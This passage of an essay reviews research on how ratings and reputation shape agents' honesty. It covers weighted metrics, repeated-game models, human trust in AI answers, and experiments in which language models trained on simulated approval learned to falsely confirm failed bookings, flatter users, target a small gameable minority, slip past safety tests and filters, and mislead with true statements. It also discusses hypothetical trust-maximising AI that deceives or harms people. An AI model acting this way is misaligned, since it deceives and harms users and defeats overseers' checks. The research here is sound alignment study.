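A company that collects several ratings can choose how to weight them. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied when some choice of weights leads an agent to do the work the evaluator wants. In their model, the agent divides limited effort among activities that affect several scores.

Suppose a booking assistant receives one rating after its reply and another after the trip. A unit of effort adds the following points:

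| Activity | Rating after the reply | Rating after the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Finding seats | 1 | 1 |
| False confirmations | 2 | 0 |
| Pleading for good reviews | 0 | 1.5 |

If only the first rating counts, the assistant chooses false confirmations. But if the first rating has a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 1, finding seats earns 1.8, false confirmations 1.6 and pleading 1.5. The assistant then finds seats, although it could still manipulate both ratings.

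Suppose instead that pleading adds 3 points. Half a unit of false confirmations and a third of a unit of pleading then earn the same two ratings as a full unit of finding seats, for five-sixths of the effort. No weights on the ratings can therefore make finding seats the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a rule that never penalises a higher score can induce the desired work only if no other mix of activities earns scores at least as high for less effort. If any such rule works, a weighted sum of the scores also works.

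To use this result, the company has to know which activities are real improvements. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued that this requires causal knowledge. Suppose a traveller is more likely to have a seat when the assistant's reply includes a booking reference, and also when the assistant retried the booking tool after an error. Rewarding retries may get more travellers a seat, but rewarding references may only teach the assistant to invent them. Miller and colleagues showed that a method for designing rules that reward improvement could also be used to work out which features cause the outcome, so designing such rules is at least as hard as finding those causes.

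The company could learn the difference by making the assistant retry at random and checking the passenger list. Past ratings alone may not reveal it, because both features can correlate equally with success.

### When future business keeps an agent honest

In the models so far, an agent earns a reward only once, but a seller who hopes for repeat business has more to lose. Suppose honesty earns 4 per round. Cheating earns 6 per round until somebody catches the seller, with probability p in each round, and nothing afterwards. Let δ be the discount factor, the value now of one unit earned in the next round. It can also represent the chance that there will be another round.

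Permanent honesty is worth 4/(1 − δ). A cheat earns 6 now and keeps the business with probability 1 − p, so permanent cheating is worth 6/(1 − δ(1 − p)). Honesty pays if

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2p)

If customers always notice cheating, the discount factor δ needs to be only 1/3. If they notice one cheating round in ten, it must be at least 5/6. If δ is the chance of another round, the agent must expect at least 1.5 rounds of business in the first case and 6 in the second. At a detection rate of 1%, it must expect at least 51.

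Honesty that rests on this calculation is conditional, and it may end when the agent is about to leave the market.

One proposal is to give advanced AI the goal of maximising the total trust that adults place in it over time, which is meant to keep cheating from ever becoming worthwhile. Its proponents argue that human deceivers usually want trust for some other purpose and need it only for a while, as a politician may need it until the election. A system that wanted trust for its own sake would always need it, so exposure would always set back its goal. Trust also grows slowly and can collapse after a single lie, which favours honesty in the long run. The proponents don't claim that such a system would be safe.

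Much of the proponents' argument depends on lies being discovered. As a system gets better at deception, p falls, and under the formula the system must be more patient for honesty to be worthwhile. At p = 0, honesty is never worthwhile. The proponents accept that the system might also be honest only until it is skilled enough to deceive people safely.

Critics also doubt that exposure destroys trust, since people often stay loyal to political leaders who lie. If a cheat still earned 3 per round after being caught, the required discount factor at p = 0.1 would rise from 5/6 to about 0.95.

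A very patient system could also be dangerous. If it cared mainly about trust in the distant future, it might imprison everyone alive today to prevent wars, expecting later generations to be grateful. If it cared more about the present, quick deception would become more attractive. The proponents suggest an intermediate discount factor but don't say what it should be.

Measuring trust is also a problem, because a system that maximised survey answers could bribe or threaten people into saying they trust it. One critic imagined a system that gained people's trust by deception and then killed everyone before they could change their minds. Rewarding the system for the sum of trust over time removes the incentive to do this, because dead people contribute no further trust. The critic replied that a system still learning could settle on such a plan before it found a better one.

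The proponents suggest combining several indicators of trust and excluding any trust gained through drugs or pressure. They also consider explicitly requiring honesty. But that would need a workable definition of honesty, and if developers had one, they could require honesty without also making the system maximise trust.

### Reputations that fade or backfire

In the repeated-dealing calculation, raters either catch a cheat or learn nothing. Real ratings are noisier, and an agent with an excellent reputation can blame an occasional bad rating on luck.

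Suppose customers are 99% sure that an agent is always honest. An honest agent gets a thumbs-down in 10% of rounds, and a cheating agent in 30%. After one thumbs-down, customers are still 97% sure, so the agent can cheat now and then with little damage to its reputation. But the bad ratings accumulate, and after about 30 rounds of cheating, customers will typically be only about 50% sure that the agent is honest.

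Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that, under broad conditions, noisy monitoring makes such reputations temporary. Customers eventually recognize an agent who only imitates an honest type, if honesty would not be worthwhile for the agent once they knew what it was like. The theorem is about the very long run, so a patient agent can still profit from a false reputation for a long time. It also doesn't apply in the same way if new agents regularly replace retiring ones, since customers then have reason to stay uncertain.

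Concern for reputation can make a good agent behave badly. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki described an honest mechanic who knows whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up. Dishonest mechanics always replace the engine. Customers can see a mechanic's past repairs, but not whether the cars needed them. The honest mechanic may then do a tune-up on a car that needs a new engine, to avoid looking dishonest. Customers foresee this and stay away, so the honest mechanic loses almost all the value of the business.

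The same could happen to an honest booking assistant. If dishonest assistants recommend expensive flights to earn commission, an honest one might protect its rating by recommending a cheap connection, even when the traveller is likely to miss it. The problem is worse with a more patient assistant, because it gives more weight to future business. If customers could see whether past recommendations were correct, the assistant would no longer have this reason to avoid recommending the expensive flight.

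### Agents that can start again

An agent caught cheating can also abandon its name and open a new account. Suppose the earlier agent, which earns 4 from honesty or 6 from cheating, can do this for a cost K and continue cheating. Honesty then earns at least as much as cheating only if δ·p·K is at least 2. With δ = 0.9, the new account must cost at least 2.2 if customers always catch cheating and 22 if they catch it in one round out of ten. If new accounts are free, cheating always earns more, however patient the agent is.

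*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines this problem in markets where AI agents sell services. It mentions ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain. The standard gives each agent a persistent token that collects feedback but doesn't tie the token to an accountable person or company, so the owner of an agent with a bad record might create another.

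In their model, an agent's reputation consists of its average score and the length of its record. A higher score and a longer record both attract more business. In each round, the agent can either serve its customers for a fee or steal part of the money they have entrusted to it and continue with a lower reputation.

A better reputation has two opposing effects on the temptation to steal. The agent has more future fees to lose, but it also handles more money. When ratings change very slowly, and with no deposit at stake, temptation grows with reputation if

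θ > f/(1 − β)

where θ is the share of each unit of business that the agent can steal, f is the honest fee and β is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee forever. Gatta and colleagues use θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06 in their main calculations. At β = 0.9, the fees are worth 0.6, so a better reputation increases the temptation. At β = 0.95 they are worth 1.2, and a better reputation reduces it. A rising temptation doesn't mean that stealing already pays, but a long clean record is no guarantee of future honesty.

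In the model, an agent that must restart with a new record after a theft has less to gain from stealing than one that keeps its old record with a lower score, because the old record still attracts customers. An agent free to choose would keep whichever record was worth more, so letting agents create new identities easily would give them at least as much reason to steal as either rule alone.

A market can instead require a deposit that the agent loses if it steals. In one set of simulations where ratings changed very slowly, temptation to steal rose with reputation when there was no deposit, but fell with reputation when the deposit was 30% of the business handled. But deposits tie up money, which makes extra business less profitable. Gatta and colleagues prove that, among agents that always stay honest, a larger deposit therefore never raises the quality of service and can lower it. They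 recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft.

These results come from theory and numerical calculations, with no data from real agent markets. The model treats feedback as predictable and leaves out fake ratings and strategic raters. When ratings update faster, the simple condition becomes less accurate, and temptation can rise with reputation at some reputation levels and fall at others.

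### A system that limits the damage

A reputation system can still protect honest users without making everyone honest. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) models people who can occasionally do each other favours. The giver loses 1 and the receiver gains slightly more than 1 on average, but by chance the receiver often gains nothing. If Bob reports no benefit from a favour Alice was supposed to do, Alice may have been unlucky, she may never have done it, or Bob may be lying.

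Christiano designed a procedure that sets the probability that each pair of users will interact. Everyone starts willing to interact with everyone else. After each interaction, both sides report what they gained, and a learning algorithm gradually adjusts the probabilities. The procedure also tracks who owes favours to whom.

The benchmark is what honest users would have earned if they had known each other from the start and dealt only among themselves. With N users and T interactions, the theorem guarantees that any group of honest users earns, on average, at least

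benchmark − C·ρ·(N·T²)^(1/3)

where ρ is the largest possible gain or loss from an interaction and C is a constant. If each user has k interactions on average and the share of honest users is fixed, the loss per honest user grows no faster than k^(2/3). Eight times as many interactions therefore raise this bound only fourfold, so the loss per interaction halves. The result holds even if most users are dishonest and coordinate their attacks. It also protects several honest groups with different tastes at the same time.

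Christiano proves that with any procedure, the loss must in some cases grow at least as fast as √(N·T), because honest users have to deal with others to learn whom to avoid.

The guarantee assumes that honest users follow the procedure and report their gains truthfully. It also requires verifiable identities. Interactions must either benefit both sides equally on average, allow payments that even out the gains, or involve one side that doesn't care whom it deals with. Users must also know what they gained before they report it, so the procedure can't protect travellers from lies they haven't yet discovered.

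Christiano also acknowledges that users can sometimes gain by breaking the rules, for example by slightly understating the benefit of a favour, and a known result in economics rules out a perfect solution in general. The procedure handles interactions one at a time and relies on a central calculation that would be hard to run in a large market. Christiano estimates that each user might need tens of thousands of interactions before the guarantee became useful, although better bounds might reduce this to hundreds.

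The procedure limits the damage each dishonest user can do, but an attacker can still do more by creating many fake accounts. Christiano suggests that newcomers pay a deposit before dealing with established users and get it back if the interaction goes well. Honest newcomers would pay a manageable price to join, while an attacker could recover the cost of its accounts only by using them to benefit others.

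## What people reward when they rate trust

Christiano's guarantee depends on users knowing what they gained, and raters often don't know. In studies comparing people's ratings of AI answers with the quality of those answers, people are only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They also give higher ratings to answers that are long, sound confident or agree with them.

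### Accuracy earns a little trust

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them. Using grades from four physicians, they classed 56% of the AI's answers as accurate and 44% as inaccurate. The inaccurate group includes answers the physicians doubted but did not judge wrong.

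In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions with an answer to each, without knowing who had written the answers. They imagined being the patient and rated what they read:

| Source of the answer | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Share judged valid | Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, accurate | 4.26 | 95% | 4.00 |
| AI, inaccurate | 4.06 | 87% | 3.85 |
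| Doctor | 3.85 | 81% | 3.68 |

Accuracy raised trust in the AI by 0.2 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The false positive rate was 87%. People's willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly among the three groups.

Participants may have been rewarding clear writing. They said they understood the AI's answers better than the doctors', some of which contained typing errors and broken sentences. Length doesn't explain the difference, because all three kinds of answer averaged 40 to 47 words.

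However, the physicians' grades are an imperfect measure of accuracy. The graders knew that an AI had written the answers, and when three of them also graded the doctors' answers, they gave the AI significantly lower marks. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may therefore have been sound, so the false positive rate may overstate how often the public's trust was misplaced.

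Exam and trivia questions avoid this problem because they have an answer key. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three language models, each with an explanation. Each participant saw 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers chose questions across the range of the models' confidence, and 50% to 63% of the answers were right, depending on the model.

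To measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants reached 59% or 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, reached 75% to 78%. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

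Steyvers and colleagues found no clear sign that expertise helped. For one of the models, participants who thought they could answer at least half the questions on a topic scored 60%, compared with 58% for everyone else, with no real evidence of a difference. Participants estimated their own knowledge, though, so real specialists might do better.

### Length and certainty

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations but not the answers. They worded the models' confidence as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and combined each level with a long explanation, a short one or none. The 179 participants saw a balanced mix of the nine versions.

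People trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am not sure" least. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of certainty. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, and the data moderately favoured no real difference between the two.

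Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be one reason chatbots write such convincing explanations, but did not test this.

The same experiment also gives the strongest evidence that raters can do better. To simulate an assistant that describes its certainty honestly, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal probability. In these cases, participants estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still didn't answer more exam questions correctly themselves, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

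People can therefore make good use of admitted uncertainty, but it lowers their confidence. If that confidence were the assistant's reward, every honest "I am not sure" would lower its reward. This benefit therefore depends on the assistant continuing to state its uncertainty honestly, or on the company attaching a statement of certainty automatically, which it could do with access to the model's internal probabilities.

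### Taking the rater's side

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how it affects people who ask for advice about personal conflicts. They compared language models' judgments with those of a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and others vote on who was in the wrong. Across 2,000 posts where the forum had blamed the poster, 11 models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

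The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people each imagined having written one of four such posts and read an AI reply saying they were either in the right or in the wrong. The two kinds of reply had a similar style. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

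The table shows how much higher or lower the average score was when the AI took the participant's side:

| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence and reliability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morality and integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief of having been in the right | +62% | +25% |
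| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, though only by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 7, even though it left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They didn't seem to notice the flattery, since they called this chatbot objective or fair about as often as the other one.

The experiment with real conflicts doesn't show that people prefer sycophancy to neutral advice. The researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of being condemned. Nobody knew who had been at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts give a fairer test, because the forum had judged every author to be in the wrong. However, there were only four imagined conflicts,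 and the researchers picked cases where a chatbot had excused the author.

The *Science* version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment in which 801 people read replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. The sycophantic replies reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 21%. The stated source made no significant difference to this willingness, and a warmer tone had made none in the earlier experiment. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective.

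The effects also held after the researchers controlled for age, personality and familiarity with AI, so the problem isn't limited to unusually gullible people. The researchers suggest that people might trust a chatbot less once they recognise that it is sycophantic, but they did not test this.

### Ratings before and after regret

These experiments asked for a rating straight after the answer, but real users sometimes find out more before they rate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

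An automated classifier looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, and for ones where users let the chatbot make moral judgements or important personal decisions for them. In some, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote every message in a romantic exchange and told the user when to send each one. Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common of the three severe risks was distortion of the user's beliefs, and fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried it.

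Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation. Sharma and colleagues saw similar patterns across all topics, so the result isn't just due to people giving higher ratings when they talk about their personal lives.

Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs that this kind of harm had already happened had a much lower share of thumbs-ups than average. But where there were signs that users had adopted a false belief, the share stayed above average, presumably because most of them still held the belief.

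This suggests that later feedback can correct a rating, but only if people discover the harm. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the classifier often identified harmful actions by whether the user expressed regret, and people who express regret are likely to press thumbs-down anyway. The researchers also could not see regret that came after the conversation ended.

The data also do not show that the risky replies caused the high ratings. Users chose whether to rate, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply.

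Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out risky replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model choose the best from samples of increasing size. The share of risky replies among those chosen changed little as the samples grew. The reward model therefore didn't filter out risky replies, but it didn't strongly favour them either, even though the users' ratings suggested it might. The prompts were artificial and the program that labelled the replies made errors, so this is only a rough comparison.

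### What a correlation can predict

In the exam and trivia experiments, right answers received somewhat more trust than wrong ones, so trust can help someone choose among existing answers. Suppose half of all answers are right, and a traveller asks two unrelated assistants and follows the more convincing one. Both assistants are right a quarter of the time and both are wrong another quarter. In the remaining half, only one is right, and a traveller who judges as well as the participants did picks it 59% of the time. Overall, the traveller gets a right answer 54.5% of the time instead of 50%.

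We can infer much less from the correlation when an assistant changes its answers to gain trust. Suppose an assistant answers questions about visa rules and gets 70% of them right. It says it is sure in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Travellers can't judge the content, so they give 4.2 points to any answer that sounds sure and 3.2 to any that doesn't. Right answers then average 4.0 points and wrong ones 3.6, so the ratings appear to track accuracy.

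| Change in the assistant | Share of answers right | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 3.88 |
| Learns more visa rules | 80% | 3.92 |
| Always says it is sure | 70% | 4.20 |

Sounding sure raises the assistant's rating eight times as much as learning the rules does. It also removes the correlation, which existed only because the assistant's answers used to show when it was unsure.

Training on trust ratings can favour accuracy even when the two are only weakly correlated. If the assistant's wording were fixed and right answers earned just 0.2 points more than wrong ones, training on enough ratings would still reinforce right answers.

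To find out what an agent could exploit, researchers need to vary one feature of an answer at random and measure how trust changes. Steyvers and colleagues did this for length and certainty, and Cheng and colleagues did it for agreement. We can't predict from these experiments whether an agent would learn to use these features in training. Participants also rated the AI in a single session, so we can't tell whether raters would grow suspicious of an assistant that had sounded certain for months.

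### Noise, constant bias and influence in the findings

Some of the spread in these ratings is noise. In the medical experiment, individual trust ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, partly because people use the scale differently. With 100 independent ratings of each kind of answer, chance would typically shift the measured gap in average trust between accurate and inaccurate answers by 0.14 points, enough to obscure a real gap of 0.2. More ratings would reduce this error.

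The physicians gave lower marks to answers they knew came from an AI. This is closer to a constant bias, which lowers AI's ratings relative to doctors' but needn't change how AI answers rank against each other. People's general overconfidence in AI is also closer to constant, except for the part that comes from long or confident explanations.

The other errors are ones that an agent can influence:

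- Length and certainty: the agent can write more, or say it is sure, without knowing more.
- Agreement: the agent can tell both sides of a quarrel that they were right and get a high rating from each. The company can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the flattering answer depends on who is asking.
- Undetected mistakes: an agent that gives wrong medical advice loses little trust, so it has little reason to take more care.
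- Regret that comes too late: the agent can give advice that pleases people now and harms them after they have rated it.

Whether an agent can exploit an error in people's trust ratings can depend on what the agent controls. Shekar and colleagues found that people trusted accurate AI answers more when the answers were labeled as written by a doctor. If the company sets the label, every answer from the same source gets the same advantage or disadvantage, but an agent that can describe itself as a doctor can raise its rating by lying.

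## Agents trained on simulated people's trust and approval

Researchers have to train an agent to find out whether it learns to exploit its raters. Many use simulated raters, which are language models instructed to respond as a person would. These can judge thousands of conversations cheaply, and nobody gets hurt if the agent learns to give dangerous advice. The researchers also write the scenarios, so they know when the agent is lying.

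### Thumbs-ups for bad behaviour

Williams and colleagues, whose experiment includes the failed flight booking, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. They placed it in four kinds of conversation:

- Booking: the user wants a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, and the hidden booking tool always fails.
- Therapy: the user badly wants to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing, and likes replies that encourage it.
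- Risky advice: the user can't decide whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- Politics: the user's question gives away their political views.

In each round of training, a second language model played the user and scored the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-downs. An algorithm called KTO, which doesn't need people to compare pairs of answers, then made replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely. The updated model produced the next round's conversations, and training continued until the scores stopped rising.

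At the start, the model behaved well except in some of the risky-advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. When one therapy user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell, the trained model called the plan clever. In the political conversations, it came to agree with even the most extreme views.

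The model learned three ways to avoid a bad rating when a booking failed. It claimed the booking had gone through, raised doubts about whether the user should travel at all, or kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book.

These results are striking because KTO has no special method for discovering new behaviour, and the model had already been trained to avoid harmful replies. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in three sizes of Google's open Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. They also trained on conversations of up to ten turns, but this training was unstable and did not make the model much more harmful.

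The researchers asked a model trained on the therapy conversations to write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, its written reasoning included the claim that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill this user, yet it recommended the drug in 19 of 20 replies. Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply. We therefore can't conclude that the model intended to manipulate anyone, but the test does show that a model asked to explain itself may make excuses for harmful advice.

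### Targeting a small minority

Every user in these first runs was gameable. That is plausible for bookings, but many people who ask for help with an addiction would dislike a reply that encouraged it. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable therapy users, who rewarded such encouragement, with others who wanted good advice. The assistant's notes described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

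Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat everyone else properly.

An assistant that can recognise gameable users can raise its average score by encouraging only them, however few there are. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's score by three points and lowers anyone else's by three. If 2% of users were gameable, encouraging everybody would lower the average score by 2.88 points, while encouraging only the gameable users would raise it by 0.06. Encouraging everybody would raise the average only if most users were gameable.

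The model also learned to treat users differently when the notes did not say who was gullible. In a version with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to give harmful advice to people who liked red and good advice to people who liked blue, and it learned this faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

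When gameable users and other users started with identical messages and notes, the model could distinguish them only by the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

Harm is harder to find when an assistant targets only some users. If 2% of users are gameable and the assistant harms all of them and nobody else, an inspector who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harm. Testing each group of users separately would help only if the inspector knew which groups to compare, and few inspectors would think to group users by favourite colour.

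Standard safety tests also failed to detect most of the change. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another answer, and whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. The toxicity test measures how often a model completes sentences with toxic text. Scores often barely changed, even when all users in training were gameable. When 2% of therapy users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The tests contained nothing to suggest a gameable user, so they did not trigger the behavior the model had learned.

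The behaviour did carry over to some situations outside training, however. A model trained only on risky advice also lied consistently about failed bookings.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they added ordinary safety training to every round, using published examples of good and bad answers. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations fell only a little. But the models scored better on the standard tests, so a company relying on those tests might have thought the remedy had worked.

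The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out harmful conversations before they could serve as good examples. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a longer list of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm and one that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

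In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded. The assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by suggesting other dates or destinations. The filter had access to the tool's error messages, and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception, yet it still let many of these replies through. They may be harder to detect than a false confirmation, which contradicts the record, because they can rely on true statements, such as a remark about the weather.

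The researchers' template for the error messages ended with an instruction not to suggest the booking after an error, which may have encouraged this result. An assistant that discouraged the trip was partly following that instruction. But the instruction can't fully explain the change, because the assistant lied about bookings when there was no filter.

In the therapy and political conversations, the filter failed in a different way. It removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. A company that removes every plain lie from its training data may therefore still end up with an assistant that lies, if the remaining examples reward borderline dishonesty.

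### How much depends on the simulated users

One objection is that the researchers built the users to be gameable. For example, the instructions for one group of simulated therapy users said they would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The experiment then shows that an agent can learn to exploit a built-in weakness, not that real people share it. Other parts of the set-up are also artificial. Outside the simulation, booking tools usually work, and people who take up smoking don't reliably have a good experience. The simulated user was often the same kind of model as the assistant, so the assistant may have learned to please a language model rather than a person.

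Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic and say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. Their main reply is that a small minority of gameable users is enough to produce the result, because the agents learned in training to find and target the 2% of users who were gameable. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations with Claude received more thumbs-ups than average, which makes such a minority plausible.

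This reply answers only part of the objection. To target a gameable minority, an agent also needs a way to identify those users and enough ratings to learn from. The simulated users gave a score every time and followed their instructions fairly consistently. Real users seldom give ratings, and the same person may welcome encouragement one day and resent it the next. How much these differences would slow the learning is unknown.

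The booking result depends less on invented personalities, because the user can't see the tool whatever their personality. Its main weakness is that the user never finds out. Williams and colleagues also cite a study in which people judged a trained model's answers, though these people were paid evaluators, not users.

### Losing track of the truth or ignoring it

An assistant that makes more false claims after training may have become worse at knowing the truth or stopped reporting what it knows. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these two explanations. Their title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

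They studied models that the team had earlier trained to please simulated shoppers. A shopper wants a product with some feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can see the prices but not the features. The assistant has a table of features, but the relevant entry may be blank. The researchers made three versions of 1,200 shopping scenarios, in which the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the entry blank. They then recorded how often the assistant told the shopper that the product had it:

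| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Entry blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The figures are for Llama-3-8B. Because the three versions were equally common, we can calculate how often a shopper could rely on a positive claim. The table supported 73% of such claims before training and 39% afterwards, not much better than the 33% that an assistant would achieve by claiming the feature every time.

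To measure the assistant's regard for truth, Liang and colleagues compared its claims with its beliefs. They asked the model about each statement as a multiple-choice question and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. The Bullshit Index is then

index = 1 − |r|, with r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

where μ₁ is the average belief in statements that the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average belief in statements that it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements that it claims are true. The quantity r is the correlation between belief and claim.

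Suppose an assistant assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 50 televisions having 8K resolution, and 0.1 to each of 50 others. If it claims 8K for only the first 50, the index is 0. The index rises to 0.42 if it also claims 8K for 25 of the others, and to 0.77 if it does so for 45 of them. An assistant that always says the opposite of what it believes also has an index of 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. A low index therefore indicates honesty only if r is positive.

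Training raised the index by 0.285, and the researchers conclude that the assistant had mainly stopped reporting the features faithfully, rather than become confused about them. This conclusion depends on the multiple-choice answers being a fair measure of what the assistant believes, which is hard to check when its other answers have become unreliable.

The assistant also did more of what the paper calls paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a seller who mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk is paltering. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch this. The researchers estimated how much paltering reduced the value shoppers got, on a scale where a purchase that lacks the required feature scores −1 and the best purchase scores 1. The loss grew from 0.49 before training to 0.89 afterwards, which made paltering more harmful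 than unsupported claims.

However, a language model decided which replies counted as paltering, and that judgment is partly subjective. People who labeled replies for the researchers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, although the language model matched the majority's label 70% to 90% of the time.

### Rating after the consequences

A shopper who finds out that the television isn't 8K can correct a mistaken rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used this idea to change the training. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and it works in four steps:

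1. A simulated shopper talks to the assistant.
2. The shopper decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the shopper discovering whether the product has the feature.
4. The shopper rates the assistant.

Ordinary RLHF omits step 3, so the shopper has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. In hindsight simulation, the outcome comes from a model that doesn't see what the assistant told the shopper. The simulator may be wrong about televisions, but the assistant can't gain by increasing its errors. Those errors are only noise or constant bias, as defined earlier.

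The researchers trained models on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. When shoppers gave ratings immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of their purchases fell, eventually below what they would have got by buying nothing. When they gave ratings in hindsight, satisfaction and value rose together.

They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each person had a requirement to meet, questioned one of the two assistants about the products, decided whether to buy and gave a rating. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

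| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People first gave the assistants nearly the same ratings, although one assistant left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. Among people who used that assistant, first ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of the decision. This is the best evidence from these experiments that training on simulated ratings can produce an assistant that misleads real people. But the purchases were imaginary, the assistants' replies were written in advance, and people took part only in the test.

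The hindsight-trained model also did better on general tests of truthfulness. On one set of questions designed to expose made-up answers, it scored 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the original model and 0.38 for the version trained on immediate ratings. This suggests that it learned something broader than how to describe televisions accurately.

However, ratings given in hindsight can correct only for outcomes that the simulation shows to users. In the test, people who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't expose an assistant that had talked them out of a good purchase. The filtered booking assistant did something similar when it discouraged people from travelling. To catch this behaviour, a simulation would have to show users what they had missed. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a single simulated outcome may be too simple for decisions whose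 effects unfold in several stages. Even after this training, the assistant may be honest only about what the simulation checks.

### Robots that plan around trust

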